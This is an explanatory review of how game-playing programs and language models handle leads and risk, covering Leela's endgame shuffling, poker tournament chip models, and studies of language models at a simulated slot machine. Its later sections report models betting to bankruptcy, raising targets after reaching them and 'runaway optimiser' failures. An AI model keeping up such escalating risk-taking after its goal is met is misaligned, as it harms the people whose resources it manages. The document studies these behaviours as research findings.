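When Leela was already winning an endgame, it often moved its pieces back and forth without making progress, which chess programmers call shuffling. It also gave away pieces and took far longer than necessary to checkmate. Users in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2020) called this "trolling", and one recalled that a version of the program Komodo with a similar search did it too.

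Leela's training gave the same reward for a win in 100 moves as for a win in 10. When many moves all seem certain to win, the search has almost no basis for choosing among them. The same is true in Go, but delay is more dangerous in chess because a player can claim a draw once both sides have made 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, or when the same position occurs for the third time.

Suppose a program can force checkmate in 20 moves, none of them a capture or a pawn move, and the count for the fifty-move rule has just restarted. It can waste 30 moves and still win, but wasting one more allows the opponent to claim a draw. To avoid this, the program has to track the count. The Leela Chess Zero developers once reported on their blog that the count had been in the wrong place in the training data, so their networks had learned without it.

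Leela's supporters disagreed about whether the habit hurt its results. Dietrich Kappe, who trained special endgame networks for Leela, wrote in the thread *Does someone have any ideas how to improve the endgame play?* (2020) that its results were "quite good" and its games "just ugly". Others replied that it sometimes failed to win endgames from winning positions.

### Checking Leela against perfect play

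Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on 20.7 million positions from nine types of endgame with three or four pieces. They included only positions in which a wrong move could change the result. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

| Version of Leela | Mistakes by the network alone | Mistakes with a short search |
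|---|---|---|
| Barely trained network | 2,062,448 (10.0%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong network | 47,586 (0.23%) | 714 (0.003%) |

With the strong network and a 400-step search, Leela made about one mistake in 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces.

If being ahead made Leela less accurate, it should make more mistakes in won positions than in drawn ones. The next table shows the strong network's error rates in four of the endgames, with the rates after a short search in brackets.

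| Endgame | Won positions | Drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | 0.30% (0.003%) | 0.03% (0.0005%) |
| Rook against rook | 0.02% (0%) | 0.004% (0%) |
| Pawn against pawn | 0.44% (0.010%) | 0.45% (0.006%) |
| Queen against rook | 0.15% (0.001%) | 2.01% (0.03%) |

Won positions were harder in the first two endgames, but drawn positions were much harder in the last, queen against rook. Only 3.4% of the positions in that endgame were draws, so Leela had probably trained on few of them. Haque and colleagues also found that the network made more mistakes when a position's distance from checkmate was uncommon. Both findings suggest that many of the mistakes came from a lack of similar positions in training.

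In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller repeated the test with up to five pieces and added Stockfish, Leela's main rival. They tested about 12.4 million won positions and 6.0 million drawn ones. Without search, Stockfish's network made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones, while Leela's made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones. Leela's error rate was higher in won positions in six of the 13 endgames with four or five pieces, and higher in drawn positions in the other seven. These results show no general tendency to play worse when ahead.

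However, the comparison between the two programs does contain a hint of carelessness. These are their error rates without search in five kinds of won endgame:

| Winning side's pieces against a lone pawn | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|
| Queen and rook | 0.26% | 1.14% |
| Queen and bishop | 0.40% | 1.14% |
| Queen and knight | 0.62% | 1.04% |
| Rook | 3.56% | 1.17% |
| Bishop and knight | 4.34% | 3.36% |

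Leela's network did better than Stockfish's in the difficult wins but worse in the overwhelming ones. One would expect this if training only on game results taught Leela's network little about positions where almost every move wins. Stockfish's network learned from the numerical evaluations of an earlier Stockfish, according to *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024). Such evaluations can still separate a large advantage from a larger one. But Stockfish also did slightly better with one pawn each, which does not fit the pattern, and the two networks differ in many other ways.

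Sadmine and colleagues tested a short search on four sets of positions and found that it greatly reduced both programs' mistakes. None of those sets came from the overwhelming endgames, so the results don't show how much of Leela's weakness in those endgames would remain with a short search.

### What the tablebase tests leave out

Neither study counts a slow win as a mistake. Sadmine and colleagues also started the 50-move count at zero in every position, and Haque and colleagues left the danger from the 50-move rule to future work. A program could therefore get a perfect score on these tests without ever winning a game, by moving endlessly between winning positions.

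Delay also gives a program more chances to make a mistake. Suppose mistakes come at random, at the average rates Haque and colleagues found for the strong network. If a win takes 100 moves instead of 10, the chance of at least one mistake rises from 2.3% to 21% for the network alone, but only from 0.03% to 0.3% with a short search. On these figures, slow play is a serious problem for a program that doesn't search, but only a minor one with search, provided the program avoids the rules that end a game in a draw.

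Programs with little or no search sometimes lose wins in this way. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to predict Stockfish's estimated chance of winning after each move, and had it play the move with the highest prediction. They labelled every forced checkmate as 100%, however long it took. In one game, the program could force checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It would still have won if it had followed that line to the end, but it had no memory of its earlier moves and could switch plans on every turn.

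*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* reports that the program sometimes drew or even lost games it was winning. To prevent this, the researchers let Stockfish choose the move whenever the program's best five moves all had a predicted chance of winning above 99%. Their largest network reached a rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest this may be partly because people resign hopeless positions, while programs play on. They also suggest that programs punish tactical errors more severely, and that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

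A clearer example comes from SOLIS, a program that looks only a few moves ahead. *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues, 2025) includes a game against Stockfish in which SOLIS had many winning continuations for several moves in a row but drew after 87 moves, moving its rook back and forth between two squares. In another game, it reached a winning endgame but allowed a draw by repetition. SOLIS doesn't distinguish a checkmate in one move from a checkmate in 20, and it has no information about which positions have already occurred. Both limitations contributed to the draws.

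### Predicting how long the game will last

As a remedy, Leela Chess Zero's developers added a "moves left" output in version 0.25 (*Lc0 v0.25 has been released*, 2020). The network uses it to predict how much longer the game will last, so the search can prefer shorter wins.

Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, with a draw at 0. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Engine parameters*, the prediction by default affects its choice of move only when the value is above 0.80 or below −0.80. Leela then gives a small bonus to moves that shorten the game if it is winning, or to moves that lengthen the game if it is losing, so that the opponent has more time to make a mistake.

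The bonus can't exceed 0.03. Leela Chess Zero's settings for the final of season 26 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) set it at 0.0027 for each move saved. When the win is almost certain, a route ten moves shorter adds about 0.027. A draw scores 1 less than a win, so this bonus can outweigh an increase of up to 2.7 percentage points in the risk of a draw. The bonus mostly decides between moves that look equally good, but it can also lead Leela to choose a slightly riskier move to finish sooner.

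In the forum thread *Lc0 soon to support chess960 ?*, Karlson Pfannschmidt, who had worked on a network with the new output, predicted "much less shuffling in won positions". It is less clear how many extra games the output wins. A contributor to the 2020 thread on Leela's endgames recalled that an earlier attempt to make its endgame play look better had made it less effective, much as some Go programs won fewer games when they played for larger margins.

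### Contempt for weaker opponents

Leela's indifference can also reduce its chances of winning when the position is level. In one TCEC game, it gave up its queen in a position that was apparently drawn either way. Warren D. Smith objected in the same thread that this ended any hope of winning against an opponent who might make mistakes. Smith suggested training Leela in games where one side has more time to think, so that it would learn to play against weaker and stronger opponents.

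The developers of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) added a setting called contempt, which makes the program avoid draws against weaker opponents. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) explains that the user enters the difference in Elo, the standard rating of chess strength, and the program adjusts its predicted chances of a win, draw and loss to match. The grandmaster and chess writer Matthew Sadler gives the example of an opponent rated 400 points lower, against whom a player should score about 91%.

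The following invented numbers show how this can change the best move. A draw counts as half a win.

| Choice | Win / draw / loss against an equal | Average score | Win / draw / loss against a weaker player | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet move | 15% / 75% / 10% | 0.525 | 25% / 70% / 5% | 0.60 |
| Sharp move | 35% / 30% / 35% | 0.50 | 65% / 20% / 15% | 0.75 |

The sharp move has more variance against an equal or a weaker opponent, but it is the better choice only against the weaker one, who is more likely to go wrong in a complicated position. Leela takes more risk with contempt switched on because a person has configured it for a weak opponent. It still chooses moves for the best average score, so it has not become risk-seeking. If the user enters too large a rating gap, Leela will choose the sharp move against an equal and take excess risk. The developers warn that a high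 setting leads "towards overplay".

A separate setting changes the value of a draw. At its extreme, a draw counts as a loss for White, which suits "Armageddon" games, where Black needs only a draw to win the match. White should then accept more risk, like the soccer team that had to win to stay in a tournament, because a draw is no better than a loss.

Neither setting changes what the network learned or depends on who is ahead. The developers also recommend contempt for games in which Leela starts without a knight. Their LeelaKnightOdds program played more than 1,800 such games online in about three months, according to Leela Chess Zero's blog.

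### Language models that fail to win

Language models have much more trouble winning from good positions than these specialised programs. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested them on 119 won positions in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with three attempts at each. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 22.1% of its attempts. It won at least once from 46 positions but all three times from only 7. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 won at least once from 21 positions and all three times from 3.

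A low success rate alone doesn't show whether a model plays too cautiously or just plays badly. Gemini's results on those 46 positions suggest unreliable play. It won 57% of its attempts, and its wins were spread across the positions almost as if every attempt had the same independent 57% chance of success. A model that always chose the safe plan would probably fail more consistently, although caution could also vary between attempts.

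The evidence from Western chess also indicates a lack of skill. In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), language models each played 30 games against an opponent that chose its moves at random. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games and Qwen2.5-Max drew 96.7%, mostly because the games reached the limit of 100 moves per side. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, won every game at its medium reasoning setting, in an average of about 20 moves per side. At its low setting, it took longer and drew 10% of its games.

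The quality of the moves suggests that the many draws came from poor play rather than timidity. Kolasani and colleagues counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, while the reasoning model o4-mini, at its medium setting, blundered on 4.2%. A model that was only too cautious would rarely give up so much in one move. The models also couldn't see the earlier moves of the game, which makes it harder to follow a plan or avoid repetition.

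*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) found that the models it tested were poor at two more basic skills, working out the position after one to five given moves and choosing the better of two moves. Training on chess can help a great deal. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), Queen, a language model trained for chess, was rated more than 450 points above the best general-purpose model tested.

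These results don't rule out some caution as well. To detect it, researchers would need models that reliably identify winning moves, and positions where a safe-looking move draws and a riskier-looking one wins. They could then check whether a model plays the safe-looking move more often when it is ahead than when the position is level.

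## Poker programs and language models with the most chips

Whether a poker player should change tactics after winning a lot of chips depends on how the game turns chips into money. In a cash game, each chip is worth a fixed sum of money, which players can collect when they leave. In a tournament, chips have no cash value. Players who lose all their chips are out, and prizes depend on finishing place.

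The poker studies below use Texas Hold'em, in which players combine two private cards with five shared ones. Before each hand, one or two players must make bets called blinds. When somebody bets, each opponent can fold (give up the hand and any chips already bet), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). In the no-limit version, players can go all-in, betting their whole stack of chips.

### When a lead should change nothing

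A cash-game player who wants the highest average profit should value the 500th chip as much as the first. A bigger stack also gives no extra power within a hand, because two players can win from each other only as many chips as the smaller stack contains. A player with 300 chips facing a single opponent with 100 can win or lose only 100.

Many experiments can't show how a poker program plays with the bigger stack, because they start every hand with equal stacks. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026), language models each played 5,000 hands against a specialised poker program, and both stacks were reset to 20,000 chips before every hand. Kim (2025) notes in *Empirical Validation of the Independent Chip Model* that most research on poker programs has started every hand from the same position, largely for convenience.

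Each chip is also worth the same in a tournament that pays only the winner, at least in a simple model. Diaconis and Ethier (2020), in *Gambler's Ruin and the ICM*, treat a tournament as a series of fair coin tosses, each of which moves one chip between two randomly chosen players. A player's chance of winning all the chips then equals their share of the chips, so going from 20% of the chips to 40% raises that chance from 20% to 40%.

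### What chips are worth in a tournament

Most tournaments pay several places, so twice the chips are worth less than twice the money. The usual way to convert chips into expected prize money is the Independent Chip Model (ICM). It assumes that

chance of finishing first = own chips ÷ all chips.

To calculate a player's chance of finishing second, the model takes each opponent in turn as the winner, removes that opponent's chips and applies the same rule to the remaining players. It then adds up the results. It calculates the chances of finishing in lower places the same way.

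Suppose Anna has 50 chips, Ben has 30 and Cara has 20, and the prizes are $600, $300 and $100. Anna's chance of finishing second is

0.3 × 50/70 + 0.2 × 50/80 = 33.9%,

where the first term covers the case in which Ben wins and the second the case in which Cara does.

| Player | Chips | First | Second | Third | Expected prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50 | 50.0% | 33.9% | 16.1% | $418 |
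| Ben | 30 | 30.0% | 37.5% | 32.5% | $325 |
| Cara | 20 | 20.0% | 28.6% | 51.4% | $257 |

Anna has half the chips but only 42% of the expected prize money, because she can't win more than the first prize and the others can't win less than $100.

Now suppose Anna and Ben each bet 30 chips, with an even chance of winning. If Anna wins, Ben is out and her expected prize rises by $122. If she loses, it falls by $148. On average, the bet costs Anna $13 and Ben $45, while Cara gains $58 without playing. Gilbert's *The Independent Chip Model and Risk Aversion* (2009) proves that under this model a fair bet always benefits the players who stay out of it.

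A tournament player should therefore refuse some bets that would be acceptable in a cash game. The player is being cautious about chips but not about money, just as a soccer team defending a late lead is cautious about goals because it wants to win.

### Why the leader can also bet more

The players don't all need to be equally cautious. Suppose Cara has folded, and either Anna or Ben goes all-in against the other, who has already put in a blind of 5 chips. Calling takes 25 more chips and makes the pot 60. The table shows how often the caller must win for the call to be worthwhile.

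| Player deciding whether to call | Cash game | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, the chip leader | 41.7% | 46.7% |
| Ben | 41.7% | 55.2% |

Both should call less often in the tournament, but Ben has to be much more careful because losing would knock him out, while Anna would still have 20 chips.

Anna can take advantage of Ben's fear of elimination. Suppose Ben has posted the blind and Anna has a poor hand that would win only 35% of the time if he called. If Ben folds half the time in the cash game, she loses 2 chips on average by going all-in. If the threat of elimination makes him fold 80% of the time in the tournament, the same bet raises her expected prize by about $6. The leader should be more careful about calling than in a cash game but can sometimes bet with worse hands, so judging whether a chip leader plays too safely requires looking at calls and bets separately.

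### Large stacks in real tournaments

Kim compared the ICM's predictions with the results of real tournaments. The test by stack size used 1,504 end-of-day chip counts, each covering at most ten players, with 9,962 players in all. The quarter of players with the largest stacks won more than predicted, by an average of 0.56% of the prize money still at stake, and the quarter with the smallest stacks won less, by an average of 0.44%. The middle half's results did not differ significantly from the predictions.

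With a prize pool of $1 million, each large stack's advantage is worth about $5,600. The evidence for this advantage is somewhat weaker than Kim's significance tests suggest, because the tests treat players as independent even though one player's gain is another's loss.

Leaders may do better because they put pressure on their opponents, as Anna does. Selection is another possible explanation, since better players tend to collect more chips and then keep winning. The formula may also be slightly wrong. Diaconis and Ethier consider the last three players in the main event of the 2019 World Series of Poker, who had 326.8 million, 120.4 million and 67.6 million chips. The prizes were $10 million, $6 million and $4 million. The ICM gives the leader a 7.5% chance of finishing third, while the coin-toss model gives 5.1%. The leader's expected prize is about $49,000 higher under the coin-toss model,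 or 0.25% of the prize money, although that model includes neither skill nor pressure. If that example is typical, the formula's error could account for a little under half of the advantage Kim found.

Kim's results give no sign that chip leaders generally waste their lead, but the results don't show whether leaders could have done even better.

### Calculating the best tournament play

The ICM uses only the sizes of the stacks, so it leaves out who must post the next blind and how a player with a large stack can threaten one with a small stack. *ICM Out!* (Li and Huang, 2026) measured the effect of these omissions in a tournament with three players, 45 chips in total, and prizes of $750,000, $250,000 and nothing. Players could only go all-in or fold, which kept the calculation manageable.

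There are 946 ways to divide the chips among the three seats. Li and Huang estimated the value of each by repeatedly solving the next hand and updating the values of the positions it could lead to. They then built two strategies by the same method, one using these values and the other using the ICM. They put each strategy in the same seat against the same opponents and compared the expected prizes.

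| Test | Average gain from replacing the ICM |
|---|---|
| One hand, all positions | $214 |
| One hand, the quarter of positions with the most even stacks | $92 |
| One hand, the quarter with the most lopsided stacks | $434 |
| One hand, with the whole $1 million going to the winner | $22 |
| One hand, with prizes of $600,000, $400,000 and nothing | $623 |
| Whole tournament | $938 |

The calculated strategy did better in 2,433 of the 2,838 combinations of position and seat, and worse in 277. Most of the gains were small, with a median of $76, but the largest was almost $37,000. About $130 of the $214 came from knowing which seat held which stack, and the rest from valuing the stacks more accurately.

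The figures for lopsided stacks combine the chip leader with the other two players, so they don't show that leaders in particular lose money by following the ICM. In the clearest mistakes Li and Huang describe, a player with a medium or small stack folds too often.

In one position, the leader has 36 chips and has folded. The next player has 5 chips, including a blind of 1, and the last player has 4. The player with 5 chips can fold and drop to 4, or go all-in. Suppose the hand is a poor one that would win 38% of the time if the last player called:

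| Result for the player with 5 chips | Value from the ICM | Value calculated from the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Folds | $158,333 | $144,825 |
| Goes all-in and wins after a call | $350,000 | $350,948 |
| Goes all-in and loses after a call | $40,090 | $54,140 |
| Average if called | $157,856 | $166,927 |

Folding is slightly better according to the ICM, but going all-in is better by about $22,000 according to the calculated values. Going all-in is better still if the last player folds instead, so folding here is too cautious. Li and Huang found 319 combinations of position and cards in which the ICM strategy usually folded even though going all-in was better whatever the opponent did. All of them involved a player in the same seat, acting after the leader had folded.

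Li and Huang also tested both strategies against two older language models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3. The calculated strategy earned $1,069 more per hand than the ICM strategy against Qwen and $997 more against Llama. These gains are larger than $214 partly because the researchers chose positions where the strategies differed. They used the language models only as fixed opponents and did not analyse their errors, so the results don't show whether the models played too safely or too boldly with a large stack.

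Against a simple opponent that went all-in with only its best 10% of hands, the calculated strategy earned $101 less per hand than the ICM strategy. Both strategies fell almost $10,000 short of the best possible reply, because neither was built to exploit such an opponent.

### How language models play with different stacks

Poker experiments with newer language models provide little evidence about chip leaders. The most relevant is *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models at six-player tables. Players normally had 1,000 chips, but in some games the researchers cut one player's stack to 500 or 100.

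Most models entered fewer hands when their stack was small. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro changed the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was already very selective, hardly changed. GPT-5.4 still entered many hands but raised less often when it had 100 chips.

The models may have played more carefully because their stacks were small compared with the blinds, rather than because they were behind. In a separate test, Rong and colleagues gave everyone 1,000 chips but made the blinds up to 20 times as large. Most models again entered fewer hands, even though nobody was behind.

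Rong and colleagues did not test a player with more chips than the rest, so their results do not show whether a large stack makes a model less cautious. They also did not calculate the best play for each stack, so the short-stacked models may have been right to play cautiously. A player with few chips has less to lose in a hand, but also less to gain from cards that seldom win but take large pots when they do.

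In *Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026), seven models played 50 sessions of 20 hands. They started each session with $1,000 in chips and kept their winnings from hand to hand, so they could build up a lead. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, $15,730 in total, and took 14 first places. It entered 28.6% of hands and made about two and a half bets or raises for every call.

Those figures are averages over all stack sizes, so they don't show how Claude played after taking the lead. Singla and colleagues measured how steadily each model played after unlucky losses and found little difference among the models, but they report no matching measure for play after a big win. It is also unclear how a model should play when ahead in these sessions, because the researchers rank models mainly by chips, as in a cash game, but also count first places.

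Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, last updated in December 2025, comes closest to discussing lost leads. Seventeen models played 100-hand games at tables of ten, and Vals AI observed that "fairly substantial early leads do not always translate to strong overall placement". Vals AI based this observation on a few example games and included no analysis of how the leaders played.

Players at such a table should often lose their leads. If one of ten equally good players doubles its stack, it has 20% of the chips. In the coin-toss model, if play continued to the end, that player would still have a four-in-five chance of not winning all the chips. Vals AI stopped after 100 hands, so the exact chance differs, but luck had a large effect there too. The same model's final chip count varied widely when only the cards changed.

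As with the volleyball agents, researchers could test whether a lead affects play by changing only who is ahead. They would also need to tell the model whether it was playing a cash game or a tournament. In the example with Anna and Ben, a good player would apply the same calling standard to both in the cash game and a stricter one to Ben in the tournament. No published study seems to have done this with language models, although researchers have compared how the models bet after wins and losses at a simulated slot machine.

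### Programs that take more risk than experts

Some game-playing programs strike experts as too bold rather than too cautious. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Brown recalling that Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held $100 to $200. Professionals usually bet no more than about the size of the pot and associated such large bets with bad players.

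A huge bet makes it harder for an opponent to justify calling. If the pot is $150 and Libratus bets $150, the opponent needs to win one time in three for a call to break even. If Libratus bets $10,000, the opponent needs to win almost half the time. Libratus could therefore win some pots with weak hands, provided it also made the same bet with very strong ones. These bets had high variance, but variance doesn't affect a risk-neutral program's choices.

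Meta's program Diplodocus showed similar boldness in Diplomacy, a board game in which players command the European powers before the First World War. It played a version in which players can't talk to each other. As Germany, it built a fleet early and left its border with France weakly defended. The plan depended on France not attacking, and it usually worked. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, thought strong players could improve their average results by copying it. He still avoided the full plan because it felt "uncomfortably committal" and he hated the thought of throwing away a game he might otherwise have done well in.

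Dharna and colleagues conclude that programs trained to maximise average reward can seem uncomfortably risky to experts, who often give more weight to the worst outcomes. If Zijlstra is right about the averages, the experts were too cautious. But the researchers collected these stories for being surprising, so the evidence doesn't show how often programs are bolder than people.

The Libratus and Diplodocus examples concern risk in general and don't show whether either program would take more or less risk when ahead. In the Libratus match, both players began every hand with the same stacks, and the program did not adjust its strategy to the running total. Diplodocus chose its German fleet near the start of the game, before anyone was far ahead.

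## Language models at a slot machine after winning

A slot machine is a simpler way than poker to test how a language model handles a lead, because there is no opponent and the player can leave at any time. If every bet loses money on average, a player who wants as much money as possible should never bet, and one who is already ahead should stop.

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six language models play a simulated slot machine. Each game began with $100, and before every round the model could bet or quit. A bet won 30% of the time and paid three times the stake, so a $10 bet returned 0.3 × $30 = $9 on average, a loss of 10%.

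In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The researchers also varied the instructions by adding every combination of five extra lines to a basic prompt: a goal of doubling the money to $200, an order to maximise rewards, a hint that the machine might have a hidden pattern, the size of the payout, and the chance of winning. This gave 32 prompts and, with the two betting rules, 64 conditions. Each model played 50 games in each condition, or 3,200 in all.

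| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average free bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

The comparison is a little unfair, because a model has to lose at least ten $10 bets to go bankrupt but only one $100 bet. The gap remained when the researchers gave both groups the same maximum bet. With all five extra lines and a maximum of $70, Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt in 20% of games when the bet was fixed and in 62% when it could choose the amount. When it could choose, it bet less on average ($48 against $65) but played about twice as many rounds.

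### How bets changed after a win

To compare bets made with different amounts of money, Lee and colleagues used the bet-to-balance ratio:

bet-to-balance ratio = size of the bet ÷ money held just before the bet

In the games with free bets, this ratio rose by an average of 28% after one win and 58% after one loss. These are relative changes, so a 28% rise would take a ratio of 20% to 25.6%.

The figure for losses is larger partly because a loss shrinks the balance, which raises the ratio of bet to balance even if the bet stays the same. The ratio rose by 10% even in the fixed-bet games, where the models could not change the bet. A win increases the balance, so the ratio falls if the bet stays the same. The table shows the next round for a model that has $100 and bets $20.

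| | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|
| New balance | $140 | $80 |
| Ratio if the next bet is also $20 | 14.3% | 25.0% |
| Ratio after the average reported rise | 25.6% | 31.6% |
| Bet needed to reach that ratio | $36 | $25 |

A model with the average response would add about $16 to its bet after the win and $5 after the loss. Lee and colleagues also found a stronger response to winning than to losing in the first version of their study, which covered four models. The models raised their bets 14.5% of the time after one win and 22.0% of the time after five wins in a row, compared with 7 to 10% after losing runs. They were slightly more likely to keep playing after wins.

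However, the 28% overstates how much the ratio rose, because the researchers counted every fall as zero. Suppose a model raises its ratio from 10% to 15% after half of its wins and cuts it from 10% to 5% after the other half. Its average ratio is still 10%, but this method gives an average rise of 25%. Since most bets did not go up after a win, a small number of large increases probably produced much of the 28%.

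Lee and colleagues have evidence on LLaMA that avoids this problem. They measured how closely the ratio followed the round number within each game, on a scale where 1 means it rose in every round and 0 means no trend. The average was 0.44 with free bets and 0.11 with fixed ones. LLaMA's bets took up a growing share of its money as a game went on, though its shrinking balance accounts for some of the trend.

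A model can also win a round and still be behind. If it loses three $10 bets and then wins one, it has $90, less than it started with. The 28% figure covers models' behavior after a win, whether or not they were ahead.

### Losing a $260 balance

The first version of the study describes one game in which a model was clearly ahead. GPT-4o-mini had $260, set itself a target of $400 and bet everything. It won, which brought it to $780, then bet everything again and lost. Both bets are above the $100 maximum in the main experiment, so this game must have had looser rules.

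GPT-4o-mini did not need to bet so much to reach its $400 target. A winning $70 bet would have added $140 to its $260. If that bet had lost, it would still have had $190 and could have tried again to reach $400 with a $105 bet.

| Plan from $260 | Ends with $400 or more | Ends with nothing | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0% | 0% | $260 |
| Bet $70, then $105 if the first bet loses | 51% | 0% | $246 |
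| Bet everything once | 30% | 70% | $234 |
| Bet everything twice | 9% | 91% | $211 |

A player who wants the most money on average does best by stopping, while a player who wants to reach $400 does much better with the two smaller bets than with a single large one. Once GPT-4o-mini had $780, it was $380 past its target, so its last bet was an unnecessary risk under either goal.

Lee and colleagues chose this single game to illustrate extreme betting. It shows how a model can gamble away a lead, but not how often models do so.

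### Targets that move

In a second experiment, the same six models played an investment game in which they chose among four options under betting limits of $10 to $70. When the prompt asked them to set themselves a target, the models raised it during 47.8 to 49.8% of games, depending on whether the prompt also told them to maximise rewards. The rate was 11 to 17% when the prompt did not ask for a target.

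These rates come from counting phrases such as "reach $150" as targets, which included some remarks that were not really goals. When the researchers counted only explicitly stated targets, the rates fell to between 25% and 37% with the request and almost zero without it. The request may explain part of the difference, since repeatedly naming targets creates more chances to change one.

A model can also change its target while it is behind, so Lee and colleagues counted a change only if the balance had already reached the old target. The request still made such changes more common in all four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that they tested through the companies' services.

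Raising a target after reaching it is costly if the bets lose on average. A player has at most a 50% chance of doubling its money before losing it all when the bets are fair, and a lower chance when they lose on average. A player that doubles its target after every success has less than a 25% chance of reaching the second target and less than a 12.5% chance of reaching the third. If it never stops raising the target, it will eventually lose everything.

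Asking models to set a target raised the bankruptcy rate in the investment game by 17 percentage points on average. The effect ranged from 33 points for GPT-4o-mini to almost nothing for Gemma. LLaMA and Gemma moved their targets far more often when asked to set one, yet their combined bankruptcy rate rose by only 2 points. Moving a target doesn't lead to bankruptcy unless the model also bets more or plays longer.

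In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models stop accumulating something once they have enough of it. They gave models long, simple tasks that required keeping one or several quantities at a target level or balancing competing goals. They report systematic failures that resemble a "runaway optimiser", a program that keeps maximising one quantity at the expense of everything else. When a task has a target level, overshooting it is a mistake even without a gamble, because too much is as bad as too little. This differs from the slot machine, where extra money is still useful and the mistake is continuing to risk it.

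### Playing with the house's money

People sometimes bet more freely with money they have just won, as if it belonged to the casino. Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson described this "house-money effect" in 1990. Lee and colleagues report that some models used similar reasoning, treating profit as separate from their original money to justify riskier choices with it.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o-mini wrote after reaching $200 in the investment game that it would aim for at least $500 "to provide a substantial buffer for future rounds". This is a weak example of the effect because the model, though it was ahead and planned to keep playing, did not describe its winnings as money it could afford to lose. The other two examples come from a model with $80 and a model about to make its first bet with $100, so neither had any winnings.

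Lee and colleagues don't report how often models reasoned this way. They searched the models' written reasoning for several kinds of gambling language, including attempts to win back losses and false beliefs about patterns, but not for the house-money effect. Talk of recovering losses was most consistently associated with the riskier conditions. The house-money effect may exist in these models, but three quotations are not enough to establish it.

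### Why models went bankrupt

Many of the bankruptcies happened before the model had a lead. Of the 769 games in which Gemini 2.5 Flash went bankrupt with free bets, 320 ended on a large first bet.

For LLaMA, the main problem was that it carried on after losing. Lee and colleagues compared four betting rules that gave it progressively more freedom:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
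|---|---|---|---|
| Every bet is $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model sets one bet size for the whole game, up to $70 | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model sets each bet, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model sets each bet, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

LLaMA's average bet under the last two rules was less than half its average bet under the first. It went bankrupt because it kept making moderate bets at odds that favored the machine, and enough of those bets will empty almost any balance.

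The researchers also altered the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma. They compared each model's activity before unusually large and small bets, then removed the difference while the model was playing. Gemma's average bet fell from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. When they strengthened the difference in Gemma instead, its bets rose more steeply after a loss than after a win, which is further evidence that losing affected betting at least as much as winning did.

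### Whether the betting was a mistake

Half of the slot-machine prompts included an instruction to double the model's money to $200. A model that quits with $100 misses that goal, but betting $50 would give it a 30% chance of reaching $200 immediately. Betting is therefore correct under these prompts until the model has $200, and some of the bankruptcies were reasonable attempts that failed. Betting after that point is excess risk, but the bankruptcy rates combine models that had reached $200 with those that had not.

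If the aim is to have as much money as possible on average, every bet is a mistake, so the experiment can reveal excessive risk-taking but not over-caution. A model that refuses all gambles, including good ones, would get a perfect result.

Telling the models the odds helped only a little. In the four models analyzed, prompts that gave both the payout and the chance of winning had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of extra lines. It helped much more to tell the models that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once gives the highest expected value. In a separate test of this statement with a $70 limit, when the models could choose their bet size, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and LLaMA's from 82% to 47%. The two GPT models never went bankrupt in this test, with or without the statement.

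Gemini and Gemma could evidently stop when the instructions made the aim and the best action clear. Their earlier betting is therefore more likely to have come from a failure to work out that they should quit than from a lasting preference for risk. LLaMA is the clearest case of excess risk, because it still lost everything in almost half of its games after being told that stopping was best.

### Results from a larger model

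All six models were small or inexpensive when released, and all are well behind the leading models of late 2026. Lee and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and nobody seems to have published results from the same test on the newest models.

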